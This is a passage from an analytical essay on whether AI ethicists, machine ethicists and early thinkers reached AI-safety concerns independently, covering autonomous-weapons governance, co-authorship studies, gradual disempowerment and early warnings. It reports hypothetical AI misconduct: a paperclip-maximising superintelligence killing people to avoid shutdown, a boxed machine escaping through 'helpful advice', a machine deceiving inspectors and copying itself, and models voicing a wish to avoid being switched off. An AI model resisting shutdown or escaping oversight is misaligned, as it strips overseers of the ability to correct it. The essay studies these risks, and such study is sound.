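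Obermeyer and colleagues drew instead on the work of health researchers, who had recognised for at least two decades that black patients receive less care for the same need, and on work in data science about how to turn a vague aim into something a program can predict. One of the team, Sendhil Mullainathan, had helped to prove that different definitions of fairness for risk scores must sometimes conflict. The team could see what had gone wrong by studying a deployed product, its data and the patients it disadvantaged, without a theory about intelligent machines.

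Goodhart's law may be a common source, but economists were discussing it before Yudkowsky was born, so, like Asimov's stories, it did not depend on him. The hospital study is therefore good evidence that people outside Yudkowsky's circle could state the problem of the wrong target precisely, which is the second of the five grades of convergence. It is not evidence that they would have gone on to ask what happens when a machine has a reason to keep its wrong target.

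### When nobody uses the off switch

Some AI ethicists have compared the list of five problems with real failures. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for cases involving safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight. They cite nothing later than 2020, so they probably wrote the paper around then.

Their most useful cases are two car crashes. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman who was crossing a road away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had put a human operator in the car to take over, but the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review how operators behaved, but rarely did. American safety investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

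Two years earlier a driver had died in Florida when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have corrected the car at any time, as safety researchers would want, but did not take control. The investigators named overreliance on automation as one of the causes.

The crashes are relevant to the debate about corrigibility. Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleagues asked how to build a machine that would let people stop it, while Raji and Dobbe ask whether those people will be awake, trained and willing to do so when needed. A safe system needs solutions to both problems, because a machine that lets people stop it might still have a fatal crash if nobody does.

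IBM used its Watson technology to build a medical adviser, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept IBM from using patients' records, so it trained Watson on official guidelines and journal articles instead. Regulators later approved a promising new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. When the project closed, no doctor had trusted Watson enough to use it on real patients. Raji and Dobbe count this as a failure of oversight, but it is also another case of developers using a convenient substitute, here guidelines and articles in place of patients' records.

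Raji and Dobbe also object to the idea of an accident, which Amodei and colleagues define as a harm that the designer did not intend. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been so willing to compromise if the law had not protected those records. If a company knows about a harm and profits from it, better technical control will not remove the harm, because the system is already doing what its owner wants.

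Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should check their safety problems against real cases. That is good advice for cars and hospitals, but it would have ruled out work on any danger that only more capable machines could pose. The paper is poor evidence of convergence, since Raji and Dobbe began with a list that safety researchers had written. But it does show that AI ethicists would engage closely with safety research when it wasn't framed around extinction. Dobbe's later paper, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), responds to the *International AI Safety Report* from the standpoint of system safety, an older branch of engineering that studies how whole organisations let accidents happen.

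### Opaque models and model cards

Both communities want to understand models whose workings nobody can read. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethicists mostly study explanations for the people a decision affects, such as a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. Safety researchers more often want to monitor or control the model. Both groups use some of the same methods, such as maps that show which parts of a picture influenced a model's answer. Safety researchers have also developed ways to trace a calculation through a model's internal circuits. Ethicists have not widely adopted these, though some have begun to use related methods to look for social bias.

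Borrowing in the other direction is clearer. In 2019, at the fairness community's conference, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji and six colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents that explain what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. AI companies now publish much longer *system cards* with their main models, and these cards usually include tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI acknowledged model cards as an inspiration when it published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022.

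The tests described in system cards have more mixed origins. Fairness researchers had shown that outsiders could audit a commercial product and embarrass its maker into improving it. But *red-teaming*, in which people attack their own system to find its weaknesses, came from the armed forces and computer security. *Safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, came from industries such as nuclear power. The evidence that safety researchers borrowed from AI ethicists is therefore stronger for the form of the document than for the tests. Without Yudkowsky, companies might well have published system cards anyway, though perhaps without mentioning loss of control.

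### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between the fields by looking at who writes papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that were about AI safety or AI ethics. They labelled each paper by keyword, and found that 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They then labelled authors by their papers, leaving out everyone with a single paper. In 83.1 per cent of the remaining collaborations, both co-authors belonged to the same field.

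The published figures imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers, and 17 crossed between the camps. About 83 therefore stayed within one camp. If people in camps of these sizes had chosen co-authors at random, about 51 would have done so. The real figure is much higher than that, but the split is less extreme than 83 suggests on its own.

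The method also partly produces the result. Co-authors share at least one paper, which helps determine both their labels, so two people who have published only with each other must end up in the same camp, whatever they think about AI.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaboration between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. This cannot be quite right. If someone whose papers had matched only safety keywords wrote a paper with someone whose papers had matched only ethics keywords, at least one of them would then have a mixed record, whichever keywords the joint paper matched. So the 17 collaborations between the camps must have involved people with mixed records, whom the researchers had presumably assigned to one side. Mixed records were common, since 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with more than one paper (51 per cent) had matched keywords from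 both fields.

The study's other well-known figure is that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, appear on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors connecting a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller conclude that communication between the fields depends on a few people. To test this, they randomly shuffled the camp labels among the authors, and separately rewired the network so that each author had the same number of co-authors but different ones.

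| Share of the shortest chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Network rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 1%, after removing the 50 best-connected authors | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |

With shuffled labels, the top 1 per cent still appear on 52.9 per cent of the chains. The difference of about five points is statistically significant but small. Most of the concentration arises because a few people in AI research have a great many co-authors, which would be true even if the two camps did not exist. The links between the camps collapse when the best-connected authors are removed, but so do the links in the shuffled network.

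The share of pairs of researchers linked through chains of co-authors is better evidence of a gap. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each camp, compared with 21.5 per cent when the camp labels are shuffled. But they connect only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are on average slightly harder to connect to each other than to safety researchers.

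The keywords are another weakness. "Explainability" and "validation" count as safety words, while "transparency" and "copyright" count as ethics words, so an audit of a hiring program could easily match both lists. When Roytburg and Miller tested the lists on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the safety list wrongly matched 41 per cent of the papers it should have rejected, and the ethics list 56 per cent. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, but still assigned the rest to camps by keyword. Some of these errors would work against the study's conclusion by making the camps look less separate than they are.

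### Who discusses whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked whether papers in one field discuss the other. They had a language model read 3,536 of their 3,555 papers and score each from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field's positions and on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They then sorted the papers into four groups.

| Group | Engages with the other field | Combines the fields' concerns | Papers |
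|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | A good deal | 72 |
| Critical bridging | A good deal | A good deal | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | A good deal | Little | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields, but their scores cannot distinguish refusal from having no reason to discuss the other field. A paper on how to stop a robot from bumping into walls would count as disengaged because it had no reason to mention racial bias. They also told the language model that sharing a topic was not enough to count as engagement. An ethicist who studied how to train a model on human preferences, a favourite subject of safety researchers, would still count as disengaged unless she discussed safety researchers' views. The 95.4 per cent figure is therefore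 evidence that few researchers write about the other field, not that few work on the same problems. It would also be more informative beside a figure for two fields without such tension, since most papers in any field don't discuss most neighbouring fields.

Few papers rejected the other field's approach outright or tried to bridge the two. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject it, while safety papers were more likely to attempt a bridge. About a third of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning and human values, which machine ethicists had been trying to put into machines since 2005. None dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from safety discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, but only one of the 21 from ethics did. This fits the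 idea that safety researchers are now borrowing ethicists' methods of holding companies to account.

The scores are only fairly reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored 272 of the papers, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the language model's. They then read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, which raised the agreement but made it a less independent check.

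The two collections are also rather broad. The ethics collection contains every paper from two conferences, one of which published Vanderelst and Winfield's experiments with unethical robots, so it mixes machine ethics with research on fairness. The safety collection contains work by many AI companies and laboratories, including a paper on a faster way to generate images. Few people would expect its authors to have a view on AI ethics.

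### Are the fields becoming more alike?

A trend over time is more direct evidence about convergence than a single count. In their supplementary material, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use a program to turn each paper's text into a long list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. They then compare each year's safety papers with that year's ethics papers. The two collections have become more similar, mostly because safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper.

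This is the opposite of what we would expect if concern about catastrophe had been spreading into AI ethics and changing its subject. It fits the borrowing of audits and documentation better. But the papers could also have come to look more alike without either group changing its mind about anything. In 2018 a typical ethics paper might have been about a court's risk scores and a typical safety paper about a simulated robot, whereas by 2025 both might have been about the same chatbot. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that researchers increasingly write with the help of language models, which may make everyone's prose more similar. They plot the trend but don't test it, and they treat it as only suggestive.

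All these measurements also begin too late to show what fairness researchers would have done if they had never heard of AI safety. The papers in Roytburg and Miller's study start in 2020, and the two ethics conferences opened in 2018. Amodei and colleagues had already listed fairness as a neighbouring subject by then.

The gap in co-authorship between the two fields does not prove that they are independent, because people can copy an idea they have read about without working together. A quarter of the ethics papers and two-fifths of the safety papers refer to the other field.

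## Catastrophes that need no superintelligence

Some machine ethicists and AI ethicists came to fear national or global disasters without expecting a machine smarter than people. They worried about weapons that start wars by accident and societies that hand so many decisions to software that people can no longer take those decisions back. Whether this counts as convergence depends on how closely their worries resemble those of Yudkowsky's circle, and on whether they had already read its work.

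### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used US Army funding to work on robots that could kill lawfully. He thought they might eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do, partly because soldiers often kill civilians in what they believe is self-defence. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that a robot does not need to kill in self-defence and should value civilians' lives above its own survival.

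Arkin's main safeguard was an *ethical governor*, which he named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that controls the robot and the robot's weapons, and works in five steps:

1. The control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns data from the robot's sensors and briefing into simple statements, such as "the target is an enemy vehicle" or "the target is near a hospital". It accepts an identification only if the robot is certain enough by a standard that people set before the mission.
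3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's own rules. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it and reports why.
4. It checks whether the mission's orders require the attack. If they merely allow it, the robot does not fire.
5. It takes the most effective weapon and looks for the firing position that would do the least damage to anything but the target. If that is still too much damage for a target of this importance, it tries a weaker weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

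Suppose the robot finds an enemy tank beside a museum. The governor blocks the attack at the third step, because one prohibition protects cultural buildings. If the tank drives away and the robot has orders to destroy tanks, the robot may fire unless every weapon it carries would kill too many people in nearby houses.

Before the mission, an operator has to read and accept every order that could require the robot to kill. The robot should refuse unlawful orders and may never set aside its rules on its own. A commander can override the governor and order an attack it has blocked, but has to accept responsibility for doing so. Arkin and colleagues also excluded machine learning that nobody can inspect from the ethical parts of the design.

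Like AI safety research, the governor is meant to restrain a machine whose other parts may propose something terrible. It also shares the weakness that Muehlhauser and Helm found in rules separate from a machine's goals, which is that a capable enough machine has a reason to get around them. Arkin's robots were nowhere near that capable. His team tried the governor in a simulator, and Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) quotes an earlier report in which Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary".

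### Three critics and a campaign

The governor depends on the robot being able to recognise its target. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argued that no machine could reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, especially where fighters wear no uniform, and that weighing civilian deaths against military gain takes human judgement. Arkin's team admitted that accurate identification was a major assumption, but believed engineers would achieve it.

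The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected that the laws of war require someone to be responsible for a war crime. If a fully autonomous robot commits one, its commander is the most likely person to be blamed, but Sparrow thought this unfair to both the commander and the victims. Arkin and colleagues answered that the operator accepts responsibility before the mission, and that armies already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles. Their answer does more to settle whom to punish than whether the punishment is fair, because an operator who follows every procedure still can't prevent the robot from mistaking a wedding party for a patrol.

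Peter Asaro, another philosopher, shared the worry about responsibility. Arkin and colleagues report that he also pointed out that a robot following existing military rules enforces a particular morality. Arkin accepted this and said his robots' morality would come from international conventions.

In September 2009 Sharkey, Sparrow, Asaro and the physicist Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They wanted states to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, and to keep nuclear weapons off unmanned vehicles. In 2013 the committee joined human rights groups in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which took as its model the ban on anti-personnel mines that most countries had agreed to in 1997.

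Wallach, the machine ethicist, joined the movement too. In Carnegie Council's *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he explained how such weapons could cause a much larger disaster than a single war crime. Trading programs have set off sudden crashes on Wall Street by reacting to each other, and two countries' weapons might react to each other in the same way. A thousand people could die in a "flash war" before anyone knew what the machines were responding to. He also feared that governments would start wars more readily if fewer of their own soldiers would die.

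Diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, in a forum where any one country can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject and three voted against. There was still no treaty at the start of 2026, and the expert group in Geneva had until a review conference that November to propose what an agreement should contain.

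The governor deals with one attack at a time, so it is little evidence of convergence on catastrophic risk. The campaign is much better evidence, because its members noticed a danger that could reach the scale of a war between great powers, ranked it high, and built institutions that have lasted for over a decade. They proposed a clear remedy, but nobody has been able to try it yet.

The campaigners also seem to have reached this point independently. Their arguments come from the laws of war and earlier arms control, and would be just as strong if nobody had written about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter against autonomous weapons only in 2015, when the campaign was already two years old. Arkin had closer contact with people who expected human-level machines. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Arkin, 2008), which presents part of his design, appeared in the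 proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, but nothing in the governor depends on forecasts of human-level machines.

### Technology that outruns its overseers

Wallach made a more general argument in *A Dangerous Master: How to Keep Technology from Slipping Beyond Our Control* (2015) and restated its main points in Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021). He argues that engineers develop technology faster than anyone can write laws or ethical standards for it. When legislators try to slow development, people tell them that they don't understand the technology and will ruin innovation. Competition also pushes organizations to adopt systems whose behavior they cannot predict. An army buys autonomous weapons because its enemy might, and a bank is under similar pressure to trade as fast as its rivals.

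Wallach's argument applies even to quite unintelligent machines. He thinks people should not accept a system whose actions they cannot understand or control, whether it trades shares or defends a country, and that those who installed it should be responsible for whatever it does. In 2016 he preferred flexible remedies, such as industry standards, professional codes and insurance, to detailed laws that the next invention would make obsolete. These are easier to introduce, but they do little to relieve the competitive pressure he describes, because a company can usually ignore a code that its rivals ignore.

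Wallach doubted that superintelligence was near, but his book still treated loss of control as one of the main problems of the age. He suggested remedies, although he described the problem too loosely for engineers to work on directly. In 2016 he told Carnegie Council that superintelligence was "a very distant prospect", but he praised the engineers who wanted to start on the problem before anyone knew whether it was real. He already knew the existential-risk literature well by then, and he had received a grant from the Future of Life Institute's programme on safe AI, to which Elon Musk had given $10 million. We therefore cannot tell from the book what he would have written if Yudkowsky's circle had not existed.

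### Agents at the fairness conference

In June 2023 the fairness community's main conference included a paper on machines that pursue goals by themselves. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid asking whether a program is an agent. They say instead that it becomes more *agentic* as it gains four characteristics:

- It can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
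- It affects the world without a person in between.
- It acts as if it had a measurable objective.
- It makes plans in which later decisions depend on earlier ones.

A search engine has little of any of these, because the scholar using it still has to choose and read the papers and write the review. A program that takes only the topic and returns a finished review has much more. A factory robot may run for months without an operator, but it does only what its designers specified, so Chan and colleagues would call it autonomous rather than agentic.

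Chan and colleagues expected companies and armies to build more agentic systems because these would be cheaper and faster than people. Raji and colleagues had shown that many deployed systems don't work, but Chan's group thought companies would sell them anyway. AI agents are now common, as the group predicted.

Several of the harms Chan and colleagues describe are large. As different groups each hand a few more functions to AI systems, people may collectively lose the ability to govern themselves, even though no single group thought the risk big enough to worry about. Power might also pass to a few people. Chan and colleagues borrow the term *coding elite* from the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade, who use it for the overlapping circle of developers, technology executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms on which modern life depends. More agentic systems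 could strengthen this elite because only large companies can afford to train the most capable ones, and because such systems could take over work that algorithms could not do before, such as running a business or setting a country's economic policy.

Chan and colleagues also bring in two ideas from AI safety. One is reward hacking, which they illustrate with a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but learned to drive in circles forever because that scored more points. The other is Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to seek power. They cite an experiment in which further training with rewards made a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or avoid being switched off. They add that expressing a wish is different from acting on it.

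The paper's remedies include tests before release, an agency that would approve algorithms as American regulators approve medicines, and a ban on highly agentic systems in fields such as energy and criminal justice. It meets the grades of convergence for noticing the hazard, stating the technical problem and proposing remedies. But its authors certainly knew the existential-risk literature. Chan had funding from Open Philanthropy and the Effective Ventures Foundation, both close to effective altruism, and another author worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

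The paper is better evidence about its audience, since reviewers for the fairness community's conference accepted an argument about machines that seek power. It probably helped that Chan and colleagues wrote about accountability and marginalised groups, and insisted that people remain responsible for what machines do.

The research they cite on concentrated power is more plausibly independent. Burrell and Fourcade were extending sociologists' long-standing interest in elites. Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe made the problem precise by working out how to calculate the effect of algorithmic decisions on the distribution of power. The problem this research addresses, however, is that some people will control the machines and use them against everyone else.

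### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who has worked on both AI ethics and AI safety, tried to join the two subjects in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, from *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

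Her example of a decisive catastrophe is Bostrom's story of a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, which make it capable enough to take over factories and power stations. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful atoms.

Her accumulative scenario is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent of people own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and fake videos are so common that hardly anyone trusts the news. Governments watch everyone, and criminals can hack into homes through smart refrigerators. Then attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody believes official announcements. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow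 into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which disrupted economies everywhere within months. This is good reason to think that a collapse would spread, but little reason to think it would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. The scenario also relies heavily on its last step, an attack that blacks out three continents. That would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed. Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version of her hypothesis that is easier to accept, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that humanity might survive.

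The distinction gives AI ethicists' research a place in the study of existential risk. Kasirzadeh cites both "Gender Shades" and the study of hospital software that used cost as a measure of need as documenting social risks. But she wrote her argument as a reply to Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, and she credits Yudkowsky with starting the modern discussion. She had full knowledge of the existential-risk literature when she stated a version of the problem and proposed remedies, such as a network of regulators who watch for harms that reinforce each other.

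### Gradual disempowerment

AI safety researchers have also taken up a similar subject. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do because they need people. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so companies have to offer things that ordinary people want. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

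If AI does most of the work that companies and governments now need people for, and does it better and more cheaply, that need disappears. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and countries face the same pressure in war. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, though it was already one when it found the oil and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

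Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of the problem. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Obvious remedies may only move the problem. If the state gives everyone an income, for instance, people who have lost their economic power depend entirely on the state. Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, because it could happen without any system disobeying anyone.

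| | Cause | How the harm grows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive risk | One superintelligence with the wrong goal | It seizes whatever it needs | Extinction or a permanent takeover |
| Accumulative risk | Many ordinary AI systems | Separate harms make society fragile | A shock brings society down for good |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI that replaces people at work and in government | Institutions stop needing people | Institutions may thrive, but people permanently lose their influence |

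Other researchers often merge accumulative risk with gradual disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes accumulative risks as leading to gradual disempowerment, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has one category for "gradual or accumulative" loss of control. The difference matters in practice because spare generators and paper records would help a country survive Kasirzadeh's blackout but would do nothing for citizens whose government runs smoothly and no longer needs them.

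Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh's scenario and Kulveit and colleagues' account for leaving out opposition. In each, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society moves towards disaster with little resistance. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, perhaps before it has done much damage, and to change its course in ways that nobody can predict. The criticism fits Kasirzadeh's scenario better, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that rich companies would influence politics and that governments with AI police could prevent protests. But that answer applies mainly to a late stage, and does not explain why voters who still had power would let things go so far.

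Kulveit and colleagues worked within the existential-risk tradition, so their paper is not an example of outsiders reaching that tradition's conclusions. One of them, David Krueger, had also helped to write the 2023 paper on agentic systems. They cite Kasirzadeh, but also earlier work from their own tradition. Bostrom had included slow catastrophes in his list of existential risks in 2002, and in 2019 Paul Christiano described one in which people gradually lose influence to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure. If there was convergence here, safety researchers were the ones who moved, taking up subjects that AI ethicists already studied, such as work, institutions and political power. Kulveit and colleagues describe the problem clearly and rank it high, but admit that nobody has a plausible plan for solving it.

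### What people lose when they lose control

"Loss of control" usually means people can no longer restrain an AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think this leaves out what people want control for. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the result, unlike a sunrise, would not have happened anyway.

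On this account, people need four things to be in control: the ability to choose and change their goals; the ability to observe what is happening, decide what to do and act; enough capacity to cope with obstacles; and people and machines with compatible goals to work for them. AI can damage any of these without gaining control itself. For example, if people flood a court with fake AI-generated evidence, the judges may be unable to reach reliable verdicts.

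People can also lose capacity by relying on AI. In one experiment that Chin and colleagues describe, people practised fractions with an AI assistant, which the researchers then took away without warning. These people solved 57 per cent of the test problems, while those who had never had the assistant solved 73 per cent. This matters only if they will need to do fractions alone. Chin and colleagues point out that few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but that they are better off because of matches.

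The definition is useful because it requires specifying who has lost control, and of what. A patient, a company and humanity can each lose control separately. But the definition is so broad that Chin and colleagues conclude the potential for loss of control has long existed. By their definition, a person loses some control when a chatbot gives them bad medical advice, and everyone on Earth would lose control if a superintelligence took over. Governments that adopted the definition would still need a way to tell which losses people could reverse.

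Chin and colleagues state the problem more precisely than most and offer remedies at each scale. They also know the existential-risk literature well. One works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and they discuss Kulveit and colleagues at some length.

### Is this convergence?

A sceptic could say that the word "convergence" is being stretched to cover almost any large worry about computers. Some of the vocabulary has become loose. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), for example, uses "accumulative AI risk" for harm that builds up over repeated conversations with chatbots, and distinguishes this from existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a stricter test, under which the disempowerment of people who survive is existential only if they have lost their influence over civilisation and have no realistic way of ever regaining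 it. Neither an overwhelmed court nor a coding elite that voters could still tax or break up would meet this test.

The sceptic is right about the point that matters most to the founder claim. A flash war and a superintelligence that resists correction could both kill a great many people, but a treaty and a rule that a person must approve each attack could prevent the war. Those measures would do little against a machine that could deceive the person giving approval. The campaigners against autonomous weapons were asking who should decide to kill, so they did not need to consider what a machine would do to protect its goals.

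The objection is weaker if the founder claim means that nobody would have organised around any kind of AI catastrophe. Sharkey and his colleagues did organise, and an accidental war between robot armies would be a catastrophe by ordinary standards. A defender of the claim could still reply that Sharkey's group founded a field of arms control rather than AI safety.

The work that owes the least to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, such as the campaign against autonomous weapons and the sociology of the coding elite, is also the least like theirs. Chan, Kasirzadeh and Chin came much closer to the question of how humanity might permanently lose control, but all three had read the people who were already asking it.

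## Other people who reached catastrophic risk

Some people who had not read Yudkowsky or Bostrom warned that machines might take control of humanity. Most were mathematicians, computer scientists or novelists rather than machine ethicists or AI ethicists, and the earliest wrote before either man was born.

### Warnings before the Singularity Institute

Alan Turing, who worked out the theory behind modern computers, said in 1951 that once machines could think they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should then expect them to take control. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) notes that he thought such machines were a long way off. His theory suggested that a computer could do whatever a brain does, and he cited Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon* for the idea that machines would take over. In a 1951 radio talk he mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments, but he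 did no research on how to control thinking machines.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave an early account of what safety researchers now call a wrong objective. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he described a program that could beat its own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He feared that faster machines in more important jobs would finish their work before anyone understood what they were doing. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum production might make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner went bankrupt before realizing he should have stopped it.

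Wiener's most serious example was a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while destroying the country. Wiener did not found a research programme on the problem, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later quoted Wiener's article to explain his own programme.

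I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even cleverer one, causing an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about it, and his article opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In 1970 he proposed an association to discuss safeguards, but no such association was formed at the time. By 1998 he suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

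The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots would outcompete people and replace them, basing this largely on the growth of computing power. He continued his work in robotics because he regarded these future robots as humanity's children.

*Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines*, which the machine learning researcher Peter Turney published with the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association in 1991, is perhaps the early article closest to today's AI safety research. Turney drew on Turing, Asimov and science fiction to ask how people could control a machine much cleverer than themselves. They could threaten to switch it off, but they would first have to know that it was disobeying, and it could outwit a human inspector. Using similar machines as inspectors would be like trusting wolves to keep each other from attacking sheep. The machine might also copy itself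 to other computers. Turney suggested giving it goals in harmony with ours, but worried that people might not understand it well enough to do so. The article covers the problem in a few pages and did not start a research programme.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had more influence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) built on Good and Moravec and concluded that human extinction was possible. He thought that confining a superintelligence would fail. He compared it to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. He thought strict rules would fail too, because they would make the machine less capable and competitors would build machines without them. Yudkowsky discovered the idea of the singularity as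 a teenager in one of Vinge's books, so in this case Vinge influenced Yudkowsky, and the Singularity Institute was partly a result of Vinge's work.

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), the article that Bringsjord later answered, Bill Joy says that he thought of sentient robots as science fiction until 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that they might arrive soon. Joy then found a disturbing passage in Kurzweil's forthcoming book. Its author predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions, until people depended on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy learned on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He thought Kaczynski criminally insane but could not dismiss the argument, which anticipates the work on gradual disempowerment by 30 years.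 Joy's article was widely read, but he did not found a research programme on AI.

### Hibbard's loving machines

Bill Hibbard, whose paper the machine ethicists turned down in 2005, had believed since taking an AI course in 1969 that machines much cleverer than people would transform human life. A popular lecture by Kurzweil gave him an occasion to write about it. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column for a computer graphics magazine, he discussed Kurzweil, Joy, Moravec and Asimov, but not Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

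Hibbard did not trust rules such as Asimov's, because he could imagine "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed a machine that learns from rewards and loves people:

1. Engineers build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. They build this recogniser into a much more intelligent machine, so that human happiness rewards it and unhappiness punishes it.
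3. The machine also learns to predict people's future happiness, and the predictions become part of its reward.

He thought a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person as a mother values each child. He also thought it very dangerous to give the machine any interests of its own, because people would not understand it well enough to notice when its interests conflicted with theirs. Michael Anderson, by contrast, gave his household robot a duty to maintain itself.

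Hibbard expected voters to reject Joy's proposed ban on intelligent machines because wealth without work was too tempting, but he thought they would accept safety regulations like those for cars and household chemicals. In 2003 he drafted a regulation for machines that could learn and exceeded a certain computing speed. Human happiness would have to be their only initial reward, and experts on human behaviour would train them to recognise it. The European Union's AI Act also uses computation to decide which models need extra safeguards, but it counts the total used in training rather than the machine's speed.

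### Would it fill the galaxy with smiling faces?

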